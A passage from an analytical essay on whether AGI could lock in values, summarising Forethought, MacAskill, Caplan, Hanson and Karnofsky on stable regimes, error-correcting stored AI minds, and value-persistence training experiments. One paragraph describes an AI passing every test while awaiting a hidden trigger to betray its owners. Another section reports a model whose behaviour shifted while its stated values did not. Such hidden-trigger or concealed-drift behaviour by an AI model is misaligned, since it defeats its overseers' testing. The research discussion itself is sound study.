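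The ruler would also depend on the people who supply chips and electricity. Power-station workers could shut down a data centre within minutes, but chip makers could only stop supplying new chips. If a tenth of the ruler's existing chips failed each year, half would still work after six and a half years, which might be long enough for him to build his own factories or find another supplier. A boycott by chip makers would therefore be a poor substitute for a refusal by soldiers, which can bring down a government in a day.

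Opponents could use AI to plan campaigns, expose official lies and find weaknesses in the ruler's systems. They would usually have less computing power than the state and no access to its cameras or police files. A government that controlled the few companies that sell advanced AI could also deny its opponents access. Models that anyone can download would be harder to block, but criminals and terrorists can use those too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore treats neither concentrated nor widespread access as automatically safe.

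Trammell and Patel suggest that people no longer needed for production might still have power because they can destroy things. They hope a society could spread enough of this power for everyone to demand a say in its laws, but not enough for anyone to devastate the world. That balance would be very hard to achieve. Unlike a strike, which workers can end when they get their raise, an engineered virus can't be called off once it is released, and it would kill the rebels' own families along with the ruler's guards. The threat would also give even a decent government a strong reason to watch everyone.

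## How AI could hold a set of values fixed

Even a ruler with perfectly obedient machines would need someone or something to keep pursuing his goals after he dies or circumstances change. No founder has solved this problem so far. In a Forethought report, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could solve it for a wide variety of values, good or bad.

### Why founders could not bind their successors

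Francis of Assisi founded a religious order that was supposed to own nothing. In the testament he left at his death in 1226, he forbade his friars to add explanations to the order's Rule. But by then the order had thousands of members, who needed houses and books. In 1230 Pope Gregory IX, an old friend of Francis, ruled that the testament did not bind the friars, and explained how they could use property that other people formally owned. The people who carry out a founder's wishes have aims of their own, and Gregory wanted an order that could function.

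A text can also stay the same while its interpreters change. The US Constitution has banned "cruel and unusual punishments" since 1791. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that states could execute people for murders committed at the age of 16, and in 2005 it held that they couldn't. The clause's wording hadn't changed in between, and its authors were no longer alive to consult.

Finnveden and colleagues point out that writing preserves too little of what its writers believed. Readers of the Bible, for example, can't find out what its writers would have thought about the moral problems that new technology creates.

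Small departures also build up when each generation learns from the one before. Suppose a founder's office passes through 50 holders, and each has a 5% chance of misunderstanding the founder in a way that later holders copy. The chance that the original understanding survives all 50 is about 8%. If each holder could instead consult the founder directly, with the same 5% chance of misunderstanding him, mistakes would not accumulate, and the fiftieth holder would have a 95% chance of understanding him correctly.

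### A mind that can be questioned

The Forethought report proposes storing the values in a mind instead of a text. This might be a digital emulation of a founder's brain, if that becomes possible. Otherwise, it could be an AI system that had learned the purpose of each rule, as well as its wording, through long discussions with the founders about how their principles apply to difficult cases. The values could be those of a particular religion, or a requirement that future decisions be democratic.

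The institution would keep this original unchanged. When a hard case came up, the institution would start a fresh copy, give it the facts and ask for a judgment. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

Some of the institution's AI systems would have to learn from experience, because a system that was reset every day would be very bad at running an economy. Finnveden and colleagues suggest having other systems, which have less experience and so have had less opportunity to change, watch them for anything dangerous. The experienced systems would not need to understand the founders' whole philosophy, as long as they aimed to do whatever the original would recommend and asked when they were unsure.

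### Error correction and voting

A stored mind is a very long string of numbers, and damage to some of them could change its judgments. The simplest protection is to keep several copies and go by the majority. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three is wrong only when at least two of them are:

chance of failure = 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

With five copies, the failure rate is about 0.001%. Each additional pair cuts it by a factor of roughly 30. An institution making 1,000 such decisions a year would make ten mistakes a year with one copy, one a century with five, and one in about two million years with eleven.

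Engineers can protect long messages more efficiently than by plain repetition, using a modest amount of extra storage to make the chance of an error as small as they like. Computation is harder to protect, because an early mistake can spoil everything after it. But a computer can carry out each step several times on separate hardware and pass on the most common answer. The hardware needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

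These measures would not protect against a local disaster, such as a meteor hitting the building. The institution would therefore keep copies in many distant places and replace any it lost, so that only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

Finnveden and colleagues would also use votes to correct errors of judgment. Before an important decision, the institution would start many copies of the original AI, present the evidence to them in different orders, and let them argue about what further copies should hear. If experience changed a few copies at random, the majority would outvote them.

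### When every copy makes the same mistake

The voting calculation assumes that the copies make errors independently. Suppose a tenth of each copy's 1% error rate comes from a flaw that all the copies share. Then no number of copies can bring the failure rate below 0.1%, and the institution with eleven copies would make a mistake about once a year instead of once in two million years.

Today's language models make many of the same errors, even when they come from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, whereas the correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Averaging three equally good forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 reduces the variance of the error by about 15%, compared with two thirds if their errors were independent.

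*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found a similar result. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models failed, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong.

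These tests concern facts and forecasts, and mistakes about values might follow a different pattern. But copies of one system should share more flaws than rival companies' products do. The Forethought report recommends using voting only to correct drift that is effectively random. For a fault that affects every copy, it relies on testing the system, finding the cause and changing the design, which works only if the testers don't have the same fault.

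### Copied rulers, designed successors and fixed beliefs

MacAskill describes other ways values could last. In his earlier example, a copied Stalin would need no constitution because every official would already agree with him.

But the copies might not get along. Finnveden and colleagues note that people's goals are partly about themselves, so each copy of a person would pursue its own happiness. Copies of Stalin, for example, would all want Stalin in charge, but each might want to be the one who rules. The copies' experiences would also diverge, since one might spend decades running prisons and another running railways. Newly designed AI systems that cared about the regime and not about themselves would probably be more reliable.

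A society could also fix its values by designing its next generation. MacAskill expects that most future beings will be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and that parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. This could stop change even without a dictator. In the earlier example of a new idea, support rose from 30% to a majority in about 35 years because 80% of each new generation accepted it. If people made sure their successors agreed with them, and nobody changed their mind, support would stay at 30%.

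Developers already do something like this on a small scale. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained language models on documents about their intended values, then gave them identical further training. Models trained on different documents could end up with different values.

Values can also pass from one AI model to its successor without anyone choosing them. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained "teacher" models to favour the opinion-survey answers of one group, such as Republicans or Democrats. They then trained smaller models on the teachers' answers to ordinary test questions, including school mathematics problems. The smaller models picked up some of their teachers' leanings, although the training material contained no opinion questions.

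Finally, people might make their own beliefs permanent. With a good enough understanding of brains or of digital minds, a religious zealot could make himself so certain of his faith that no evidence could ever change his mind. A party member might do the same to prove his loyalty. MacAskill also expects social pressure on ordinary people to make themselves unable to accept views that their neighbours find repugnant. People would have no reason to undo some of these changes, such as a choice to obey a particular teacher and to keep wanting to obey him. This would matter most for the long-term future if the people who did it also held power for a very long time.

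### Why there might be nothing to repress

MacAskill thinks a dictatorship after AGI would more probably have citizens designed to support it sincerely than the secret police and hostile population usual in fiction. If the ruler were certain that the citizens would never rebel, he would have no reason to watch them. Such a country might even hold free elections, since its citizens would always vote for the same values.

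This would be hard to know for certain. If the design failed in one case in 100,000, a country of a billion would have 10,000 dissidents. They would find it hard to start a revolt, since successful revolts usually depend on other people changing sides. The ruler would face a greater difficulty at the beginning, when the population still consisted of people nobody had designed. The ruler would have to persuade them, control them or wait for them to die.

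If reliably loyal AI systems did all the essential work, the regime would also have little reason to censor its critics, according to Finnveden and colleagues, because the critics could not threaten it. But if certain arguments could change the AI systems' own values, they say the regime might have to stop people from discovering or spreading those arguments.

### Whether anyone can align the AI in the first place

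All of this assumes a solution to alignment, which nobody has. Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the problem. The AI would need roughly human ability, so its makers would not have to control anything far smarter than themselves. Its values also would not have to match the founders' exactly. A founder might prefer an AI that mostly shared his values to a long line of human successors who each changed them a little.

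They add that the AI could be slow and expensive, because an institution with no serious rivals could ban unaligned AI and study its own for as long as it liked. This reply is weaker than it looks, because the institution would have to become dominant first and would probably need competitive AI to do so. They also accept that if misaligned AGI spread widely, there might be no time to fix the problem.

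Testing is also limited because an AI system could behave well in every test while waiting for a signal that its testers can't produce. For example, checking that two prime numbers multiply to a given very large number is easy, but finding them can be practically impossible. A system could therefore betray its owner only when someone showed it the right pair. Finnveden and colleagues suggest placing a system under supervision whenever it meets an input of this kind, or reading its internal computations to discover the plan. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to commit the necessary resources could build AI it understood well enough.

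### Whether learning would change its goals

Error correction ensures that a computer stores and runs a program correctly. It can't prevent value drift, an unintended change in an AI system's goals, when the drift results from the program learning as designed.

If an AI system kept its goals in a separate file that learning never changed, protecting that file would be enough to keep its values fixed. People's values seem to be mixed up with their habits, intuitions and knowledge, and they change with age, hunger, argument and the people around them. Finnveden and colleagues think that evolution probably favoured some of this flexibility and that designers could leave much of it out of an AI, but they can't rule out drift if an AI's values are also mixed up with the rest of what it learns.

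A goal can also shift because the concepts in it shift. Suppose an AI system's purpose is to protect the people of a country, and its citizens then start making digital copies of themselves. If the system comes to think of the copies as people, following the same instructions will require it to act quite differently.

The main defence is to limit the power of systems that have learned a great deal, and to reset them often. This could be a moral catastrophe if the systems were conscious and resetting harmed them, but an unscrupulous ruler might do it anyway.

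### Whether trained values last in today's models

Developers train a language model in stages. They first pretrain it on an enormous amount of text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and often go on to reward or rank its answers. Researchers can test whether values from one stage survive the next.

The effects of training text on a model's behaviour can persist through later training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several versions of a fairly small model, one of them with about 1% extra text describing AI systems that behaved well, then gave all the versions the same further training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version with the extra text chose the misaligned option in 9% of test questions, compared with 34% for the ordinary version. In *Teaching Claude Why*, an Anthropic study of its own models, Kutasov, Jermyn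 and colleagues (2026) report that documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow made experimental versions behave better, and that the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found in *Value Drifts* that fine-tuning on examples largely set a model's values, and did so quickly. In one model, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points and was close to its peak after 9% of the fine-tuning. The next stage, which trains the model to prefer some answers to others, rarely changed such values much. But the two answers in a standard training pair usually expressed almost the same values. When the researchers used pairs with clearly different values, the model's values did change.

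A small amount of contrary training can largely undo a value that an AI has been trained to hold. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI dispatcher chooses trading ships. They trained a model on 190 million tokens (words or pieces of words) about dispatchers who follow an ethical charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. In a second version, they replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter, and the rate dropped to 13%.

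In conversation, the second model still endorsed the charter about as often as the first. An institution that checked its AI systems by asking about their values could therefore miss a large change in their behavior.

How easily a value disappears also depends on the training method. Liu and colleagues began with eleven versions of a model whose answers ranged from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. Fine-tuning them again on a roughly even mixture of opinions removed the leaning from all eleven. Training them on preferences between answers, also with an even mixture, left them close to where they had started. For some combinations of methods and starting points, no mixture the researchers used could restore the balance.

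In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make good behaviour harder to remove by devoting 5% of one stage of training to traits such as truthfulness and fairness. When they later trained the model to give bad medical advice, its behaviour on other tests worsened less than a comparison model's. They say they have not isolated the reason. An earlier study, *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), found that further training tends to pull models back towards what they learned in pretraining, and that the effect is stronger in larger models. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that, in that study, more deeply aligned models reverted faster.

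Trained values seem to last fairly well when later training has little to do with them, and much less reliably when it contradicts them. These experiments provide very little evidence about whether values would last for centuries. Researchers deliberately retrained the models, often small ones, and measured the results mostly with short questions. None of the models worked for decades under supervisors who could reset it. The stored original in the Forethought proposal would not receive any further training, so the experiments are relevant only to the systems that keep learning.

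Longer tests would also have limits. If each copy of an AI system had an independent 0.1% chance of drifting in any year, running 3,000 copies for a year would give about a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. But the test would miss drift that begins only after fifty years of experience.

### Cases the founders never considered

The original values may sometimes contain no answer to a new question. Suppose the founders banned gambling, and the institution must decide whether to allow a market in which people bet on the results of scientific experiments. Fresh copies of the original AI might allow it if they hear about the scientific benefits first, and forbid it if they hear about the bettors' losses first. If the copies voted, the result would depend on how many had heard the evidence in each order.

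Finnveden and colleagues treat this kind of disagreement as a warning sign. Another is when a well-informed copy reaches a conclusion and a less-informed copy, after hearing a fair summary, confidently rejects it as breaking a rule that the less-informed copy treats as unbreakable. In such cases, a cautious institution could pick an option that is clearly not disastrous, even if it is not the best, and keep its AI systems away from that question in future.

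The dispatcher experiment suggests that describing a principle is not enough to make a model apply it. In one test, Baines and colleagues gave the model fine-tuning examples of only five of the charter's seven clauses. It followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read about the charter. Future systems that had discussed thousands of cases with their founders might do much better, but they would still meet cases unlike any they had discussed.

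### Whether reflection leads everyone to the same place

People who start with different values might come to agree if they thought for long enough. This could happen if there are moral facts, as moral realists believe, and careful inquiry discovers them. It could also happen through "evidential cooperation in large worlds". On this view, if the universe contains many agents who reason as we do, our choice to compromise with other values is evidence that they will compromise too, which gives everyone a reason to compromise.

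Finnveden and colleagues concede that such convergence would defeat part of their claim. Institutions that pursued philosophy ambitiously would all end up behaving in much the same way, so founders could not fix many different sets of values. The claim would then hold only for institutions that refused some kinds of philosophical inquiry, and the researchers hope that few would.

That hope is more plausible for a democracy than for a dictatorship. A ruler who wants to stay in charge has little reason to fund research that might persuade his guards to stop obeying him, and a zealot who has made himself certain of his faith can't be argued out of it. Nobody knows whether reflection would lead to agreement even among people who welcomed it.

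### The price of stopping inquiry

Even an incoherent set of values can last if nobody is allowed to examine it. An institution that feared its values would drift could stop philosophical research. A more fearful one could stop technological and social change altogether, so that its AI systems would rarely encounter new situations.

This would preserve the founders' mistakes along with their principles. A regime that wrongly believed animals feel no pain, for example, would have forbidden the research that could correct the mistake. It would also be hard to ban philosophy alone, because research on the brain or on AI raises questions about who can suffer and who counts as a person.

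A complete halt would also reduce growth. If one country grew by 1% a year and an equally rich rival grew by 3%, the rival would be about seven times as rich after a century. So only an institution without serious rivals could safely stagnate. Even that institution could not outlast the Earth if it stopped before learning to settle in space.

### How confident the authors are

Finnveden and colleagues do not regard every part of their argument as equally secure:

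| Step | Their confidence |
|---|---|
| Storing detailed values without losing information | "Solid" |
| Building AI that shares the values | Less certain, but probably achievable with enough time and investment |
| Preventing drift inside the institution | Less certain, but more likely than not |
| Surviving disasters and opponents, once dominant | "Solid", except against aliens |

They know of no credible objection to the possibility of total stability, but they also have no argument that rules out every source of drift. They are most confident about a civilisation that lasts for millions of years on Earth, because it could stagnate completely. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and they regard a probability of at least 20% for this as fairly well supported.

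These figures are three people's judgments, not calculations. If the two less certain steps were independent and nothing else could go wrong, each would need a probability of about 71% for the whole plan to be more likely than not to work. The figures are also conditional on AGI existing and on someone making a serious effort to build such an institution. Finnveden and colleagues do not claim that anyone will. They think it possible that almost nobody would create an institution whose goal they could not change if they later changed their minds.

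## Whether lock-in could become worldwide and permanent

A country whose AI guards never rebelled and never changed their values could still lose a war. It could also become so much poorer than its neighbours that its leaders abandoned its founding ideas. Its values could last indefinitely only if these outside threats ended, and writers on lock-in discuss three ways that could happen. One institution might come to dominate the world, several powers might each become too dangerous to attack, or there might be no inventions left to discover that could upset the balance of power.

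### A dominant institution

In their Forethought report, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call an institution dominant if it has uncontested military and economic superiority. It could be a world government, a single country, an alliance or a company. If it could also produce any number of reliably loyal AI systems, they argue, nobody on Earth could overthrow it. People could not weaken it by refusing to work, because AI would do every essential job. Opponents would have to attack it, and it could watch for attacks.

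Finnveden and colleagues consider what it would cost to have a human-level AI watch every person all the time. In 2022, chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, more than six times what the world economy produces. But they cite estimates that the price of computing has fallen 6- to 300-fold each decade. The bill would fall to about 2% of world output in one decade at the fastest rate, or to 3% in about three decades at the slowest.

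They doubt that an institution would need to go that far. It would mainly have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or leaving for parts of space it did not control. They are least sure about cyber-security, because a single hack might do more damage in a world with centralised power.

The United States came close to dominance in 1945, when it had the world's largest economy and only nuclear weapons. Its monopoly ended in 1949, when the Soviet Union, helped by spies inside the American programme, tested a bomb sooner than American intelligence had expected. For most of those four years the United States had at most a few dozen bombs, so it could not have been sure of defeating the Soviet army.

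A lead in AI might be harder to close. If AI capability doubles every year, a country six months ahead is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If AI then speeds up its own development until capability doubles every month, a six-month lead would make the country 64 times as capable. Holden Karnofsky suggests in *Weak point in “most important century”* that a lead of a few months could become the equivalent of several centuries of scientific progress. But the rival might steal the technology, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb, or attack before the gap became too wide.

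Countries could also create a dominant institution by agreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), arguably no world government has ever existed, although rulers and philosophers have proposed one since ancient times. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) reports that Alexander Wendt, a scholar of international relations, considers one inevitable, while the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* calls one highly unlikely any time soon. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a world government has not been technologically feasible for very long, so its absence so far is weak evidence about the future.

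A government that has defeated every rival can still be overthrown from within. The state of Qin had conquered the other Chinese kingdoms by 221 BC, but rebels destroyed its dynasty about 15 years later. Qin depended on conscripts and officials who could change sides, so a world government would need dependable AI, or some other source of loyalty, to last much longer.

### Caplan's totalitarian dilemma

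The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2005) asks whether the great totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were bound to be short-lived or the world was lucky. Foreign armies ended Hitler's regime, while the Soviet and Chinese regimes softened after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan concludes that a totalitarian regime can last only if it produces successors who still believe in it.

Rival countries make permanent lock-in difficult. A ruling party that wants modern aircraft has to let some of its young people learn how foreigners build them, and some will come home doubting what the party taught them. If the party keeps them at home, they are less likely to develop these doubts, but its aircraft will be worse. Caplan calls this the "totalitarian dilemma". A totalitarian world government would not face it, because it would have no rivals to keep up with and no freer country for its future leaders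 to envy.

A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, adds that such a government could be more oppressive than any before it, as well as longer-lasting. Technology might also make it easier to choose successors. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, better lie detectors could help a regime avoid hiring people who aren't true believers, or find and remove them later.

The argument is convincing about foreign rivals, but subjects of a world government could still make other comparisons. They could read about freer times or notice that one province was better run than another, unless the regime censored history and ran every province alike.

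A democratic world government might also never become totalitarian. One of Caplan's readers doubted this, because officials would ignore constitutional limits more readily if their subjects had nowhere to flee. Another replied that a would-be despot in a global federation would have no foreign enemy, the usual excuse for emergency powers. Both effects are plausible, and nobody knows which would be stronger.

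Caplan worries that exaggerated fears of other disasters could persuade countries to unite under a world government, and that unification would turn out to be the greater threat (Econlib, 2008).

### Powers that cannot conquer one another

Permanent stability might be possible without a single winner if there is defence dominance, meaning that holding territory or resources is much easier than taking them. Suppose one country has 10% of the world's military resources, and everyone else unites against it with the other 90%. The country is safe if conquering it takes more than nine times the resources needed to defend it. If conquest took 100 times as many resources as defence, even a country with 1% would be safe.

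Whoever held territory when such a period began could keep it, so the initial division would matter a great deal. Strong enough defences would also free a closed regime from Caplan's dilemma. It could let its science decay and keep its future leaders ignorant of the outside world, because falling behind would no longer be dangerous.

In his Forethought essay on path dependence, MacAskill gives castles and trench warfare as past examples of defence dominance, and neither lasted. On the Western Front, machine guns, barbed wire and artillery stopped both sides from advancing far between late 1914 and early 1918. Then new infantry tactics, better use of artillery and, on the Allied side, large numbers of tanks allowed armies to advance again. MacAskill says defence dominance could be permanent only if it lasted until people had no major weapons left to invent.

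Nuclear weapons have discouraged conquest for much longer, although they do so through the threat of retaliation rather than by making defence easier. No nuclear power has lost its independence to a foreign army. But the Soviet Union broke up in 1991 with tens of thousands of warheads, which were no use against officials and republics that no longer wanted it to exist. A regime protected only from conquest could still fall in any of the other ways.

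Defence dominance would also preserve whatever variety of societies existed when it began. A world of fifty unconquerable countries might contain several terrible regimes that no outsider could remove, along with free societies that those regimes could not destroy.

### No more inventions

Technological maturity is a state in which no major technology is left to invent. No major new technology could then expose a ruler's weakness, as steam-powered warships did to Japan's shoguns. MacAskill expects inventions to become less frequent well before that point, as fewer remain. He also thinks advanced AI would forecast events well enough for leaders to avoid many of the mistakes that have led others to lose power.

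No society has come near technological maturity, but some have gone for centuries with little technological change. Pharaohs ruled Egypt for most of 3,000 years, and the deserts beside the Nile helped keep invaders out. Sacred kingship and many of the same gods lasted throughout. But historians count about thirty dynasties, and the country split into rival kingdoms several times. Slow technological change seems to have helped preserve Egypt's institutions and beliefs more than its ruling families.

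A society might also wrongly believe that it had reached technological maturity. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson thought that physicists had probably established most of the great principles of their subject. By 1905 they had discovered X-rays, radioactivity and the electron, and Einstein had published his special theory of relativity. Even a society that had invented everything could have a revolution, because rebels can use existing weapons.

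Finnveden and colleagues think the world's values might stop changing without anyone planning it, if technological maturity arrived together with an end to ageing and cheap, reliable ways of giving AI any goal. An AI system's goals would also have to make no difference to how well it could gain resources and power, because otherwise some values would keep displacing others.

### Escape velocity

A government could make its rule permanent in stages. It could reach MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity" by using each period of secure rule to gain a longer one, as in his sequence of 10, 20 and 40 years. Finnveden and colleagues think this gradual approach makes lock-in easier to begin, because leaders can spread the cost over time, improve their technology as they go and put off deciding which values to make permanent. They could start by preventing wars and coups, and make their regime harder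 to change only as they grew more certain of what they wanted.

Fast technological change could push leaders to start stabilizing society. If AI made wars and power struggles happen 100 times as fast, a leader would live through a century of upheaval in a single year. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that leaders might have to make society far more stable just to live out their natural lifespans. Extending that stability might then take relatively little extra effort.

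The process works only while the removal rate keeps falling. In the earlier example, the leaders began with a 90% chance of lasting ten years, or a removal rate of about 1% a year. Their prospects depend on whether that rate never falls, falls for only the first four periods (150 years in all), or keeps falling.

| What happens to the leaders' risk | In power after 150 years | In power after about 10,000 years | In power forever |
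|---|---|---|---|
| The removal rate stays at about 1% a year | 21% | Practically zero | Zero |
| It halves each period for 150 years, then stays at about 0.13% a year | 66% | About one in a million | Zero |
| It keeps halving, so each period carries the same 10% risk | 66% | 35% | Zero |
| It falls faster still, so the risk per period also halves each time | 82% | 81% | 81% |

Leaders who stopped making progress after 150 years could expect to rule for roughly another 760 years. That would be a disaster under a bad regime, but it would not be permanent.

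The rate could probably fall extremely low before natural disasters kept it from falling further. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate of about a 1 in 10,000 chance that natural disasters will cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation this century. AI systems with nuclear power could keep running through years of darkness after an asteroid impact. An undetected flaw shared by all the regime's AI systems could be a bigger obstacle, because the leaders can't reduce a risk they don't know about.

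### Settling space

The first owners of star systems might be able to keep them. MacAskill thinks minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small robotic spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way at close to the speed of light. If star systems are much easier to hold than to take, a rule of "finders keepers" would give lasting power to whoever was strongest at launch, and an auction would give it to whoever was richest.

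The great powers might instead agree beforehand on how to divide space. Spain and Portugal split the newly explored lands outside Europe between them in the 1494 Treaty of Tordesillas, but England, France and the Netherlands ignored it and took colonies of their own. An agreement about space would need better enforcement.

A message takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so no central government could supervise distant settlements. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in would continue anyway if every expedition carried AI with the same fixed values. Nobody knows whether star systems would be easy to defend.

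### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that immortal AI would not necessarily take over the world or keep its values. Biologists long thought individual bacteria were immortal, yet they compete fiercely. Cities, clubs and nations can outlive all their members, but their values change. Computer programs don't age, but they gradually stop working well as people keep altering them. One of Hanson's readers added that companies age as founders leave and bureaucracy grows.

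Defenders of the lock-in argument can accept these examples. A city changes because new people run it, and a company founded by an AI would not have to lose its founder. Programs usually fail because the hardware and software around them have changed, but a stored copy remains the same. That is why Finnveden and colleagues want an institution to keep its original AI unchanged and consult it. Hanson's objection applies more strongly to the AI systems that would do the institution's daily work, since they would have to keep learning.

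Hanson also thinks that MacAskill relies on "foom", in which one AI improves itself so quickly that it overpowers everyone else. Hanson has long doubted that this will happen. If he is right, worldwide lock-in becomes less likely, but it could still come about if countries formed a world government by treaty, or if one country locked in its own values and later became dominant.

He also argues that even a power that ruled Earth for a very long time would meet competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so its rule would not be permanent. Finnveden and colleagues agree that aliens could end a lock-in. But a billion years is about 200,000 times as long as recorded history, so most of the reasons people worry about lock-in would still apply.

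Hanson's most important objection is to MacAskill's remedy. MacAskill would like humanity to spend a long time reflecting on its values before it does anything irreversible, and to stop the most aggressive societies from crowding out the rest in the meantime. Hanson replies that any authority strong enough to do this could lock in values itself, probably much sooner than competition would. MacAskill recognises a version of this problem in his book, where he calls it the "lock-in paradox", but Hanson thinks he badly underrates it.

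This objection offers little reassurance to anyone who fears lock-in, because it assumes that a central authority could cause it. Competition also has dangers. In *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, Assadi discusses how the spread of farming produced a world that few people would have chosen. He considers ways to avoid a repeat, including world government and a strong advantage for defenders, but these conditions could also make a bad regime permanent.

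### Karnofsky's weak point

Karnofsky has argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century in history, partly because advanced AI could make societies stable for billions of years. He lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his argument and describes his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy". He is fairly comfortable with the idea that technology could end ageing and resource shortages and let rulers control everything that happens in their countries. He is less sure that it could end competition between societies, the factor Hanson had emphasised in criticising him, since other governments can attack a government however well it controls its own population.

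Karnofsky replies that competition might end through any of the routes already described, from a decisive lead in AI to an agreed division of the galaxy. It might also continue and still produce a predictable result. If societies fought over resources forever, the survivors might all be hard-working, aggressive beings who did little except compete, and the same kind of life would continue to fill the galaxy even as governments kept falling.

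He also thinks most of his case holds without lock-in. If AI comes to run the world this century, people alive now will have had the last chance to shape that transition, whether or not anything stays fixed afterwards. That is a good reason to care about AI, but it does not make lock-in more likely.

### Whether influence washes out

A more general objection is that the effects of nearly everything people do fade over time. Suppose a reform raises the chance that a country is free by ten percentage points, and a fifth of the remaining effect disappears each century. After 1,000 years the reform still adds about one point, and after 5,000 years it adds practically nothing. Some people conclude that only preventing extinction can make a predictable difference to the distant future.

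If lock-in fixed the country's political system after 200 years, 6.4 of the ten points would remain permanently. The objection therefore holds only if lock-in never happens.

MacAskill's book compares society to molten glass that people can still shape but that may soon harden. He claims that history starts out malleable and later becomes rigid, which Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls contentious. In the essay, MacAskill replies to people who point to history's constant upheavals by comparing history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably and then settles in one slot.

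The roulette wheel comparison shows only that a long period of change can end. Friction stops the wheel, and something would also have to stop change in history. MacAskill suggests that the end of ageing, rivalry and invention could do this, so the reply is only as strong as the case for each of them.

He also argues that people who accept this objection should doubt the value of preventing extinction. If humans died out, another species or aliens might well take our place, and a consistent sceptic has no reason to expect them to do worse. The chance of being replaced could make preventing extinction about 75% less valuable. Preventing an AI takeover would likewise have no predictable long-term benefit unless we could say that a civilisation run by AI would be worse than one run by people.

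Past actions have also affected the distant future, but hardly anyone could have predicted how. Karnofsky's *Some additional detail on what I mean by “most important century”* (Cold Takes) describes the effects of earlier centuries as highly chaotic. His argument requires people close to the transition to foresee the effects of their choices better than their ancestors did, which nobody has yet been able to test.

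### Whether anyone would choose it

Finnveden and colleagues accept that even if lock-in is feasible, perhaps no one would choose it. Karnofsky likewise stresses that a government able to lock in its society might decide not to.

The usual reply is that opportunities for lock-in would recur. If only 5% of a dominant institution's leaders would try to make their rule permanent, and a new leader took over every ten years, there would be about a 92% chance of at least one attempt within 500 years. Karnofsky points out that a society opposed to lock-in can always change its mind later, but may never get the chance to once it has chosen lock-in. According to Finnveden and colleagues, a society that managed to rule out lock-in forever would itself have made something permanent.

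MacAskill thinks many people in history would have tried to make their beliefs permanent. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. But eliminating one rival is much easier than making your own beliefs permanent. Two centuries after the Cathars disappeared, parts of the same region became strongholds of French Protestantism.

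Some leaders have given up power when they could probably have kept it, as George Washington did in 1797. Past leaders knew they would soon die, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to what people would do if they could rule for thousands of years.

People with good intentions could cause lock-in too. Finnveden and colleagues note that many groups would want to ban civilisation-destroying weapons permanently, because a single use could be fatal. Enforcing such a ban might require worldwide surveillance, which later leaders could use for other purposes. Great wealth would make stability easier to afford, but Finnveden and colleagues expect getting countries to agree to be a bigger obstacle than cost.

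### What the probabilities rest on

All the published probabilities are personal judgements. In 2008, long before today's AI, Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next 1,000 years and last for at least another 1,000. If the risk were the same in every century, that would be about 0.5% per century. He admits that the figure involves guesswork and says he has never lost a night's sleep over it.

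80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, breaks the risk into three questions: whether totalitarian regimes will arise, whether one could dominate the world and whether it could last forever. Small changes in the probabilities assigned to these can greatly change the combined chance. If the probabilities were 50%, 10% and 10%, the combined chance would be 0.5%, but doubling each of them would raise it to 4%.

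MacAskill guesses that the expected variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, will fall by about a third this century. His guess covers more than totalitarianism, and he expects most of the fall to come from causes other than human extinction or AI disempowering humanity. For example, if the future will turn out either wonderful or worthless, with a 50% chance of each, the variance falls by a third if events this century move the chance of a wonderful future to 79% or 21%.

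It also falls by a third, on average, if this century has a one in three chance of settling the matter completely and a two in three chance of settling nothing. MacAskill's figure is therefore compatible with either a certainty of moderate influence or a substantial chance of total lock-in.

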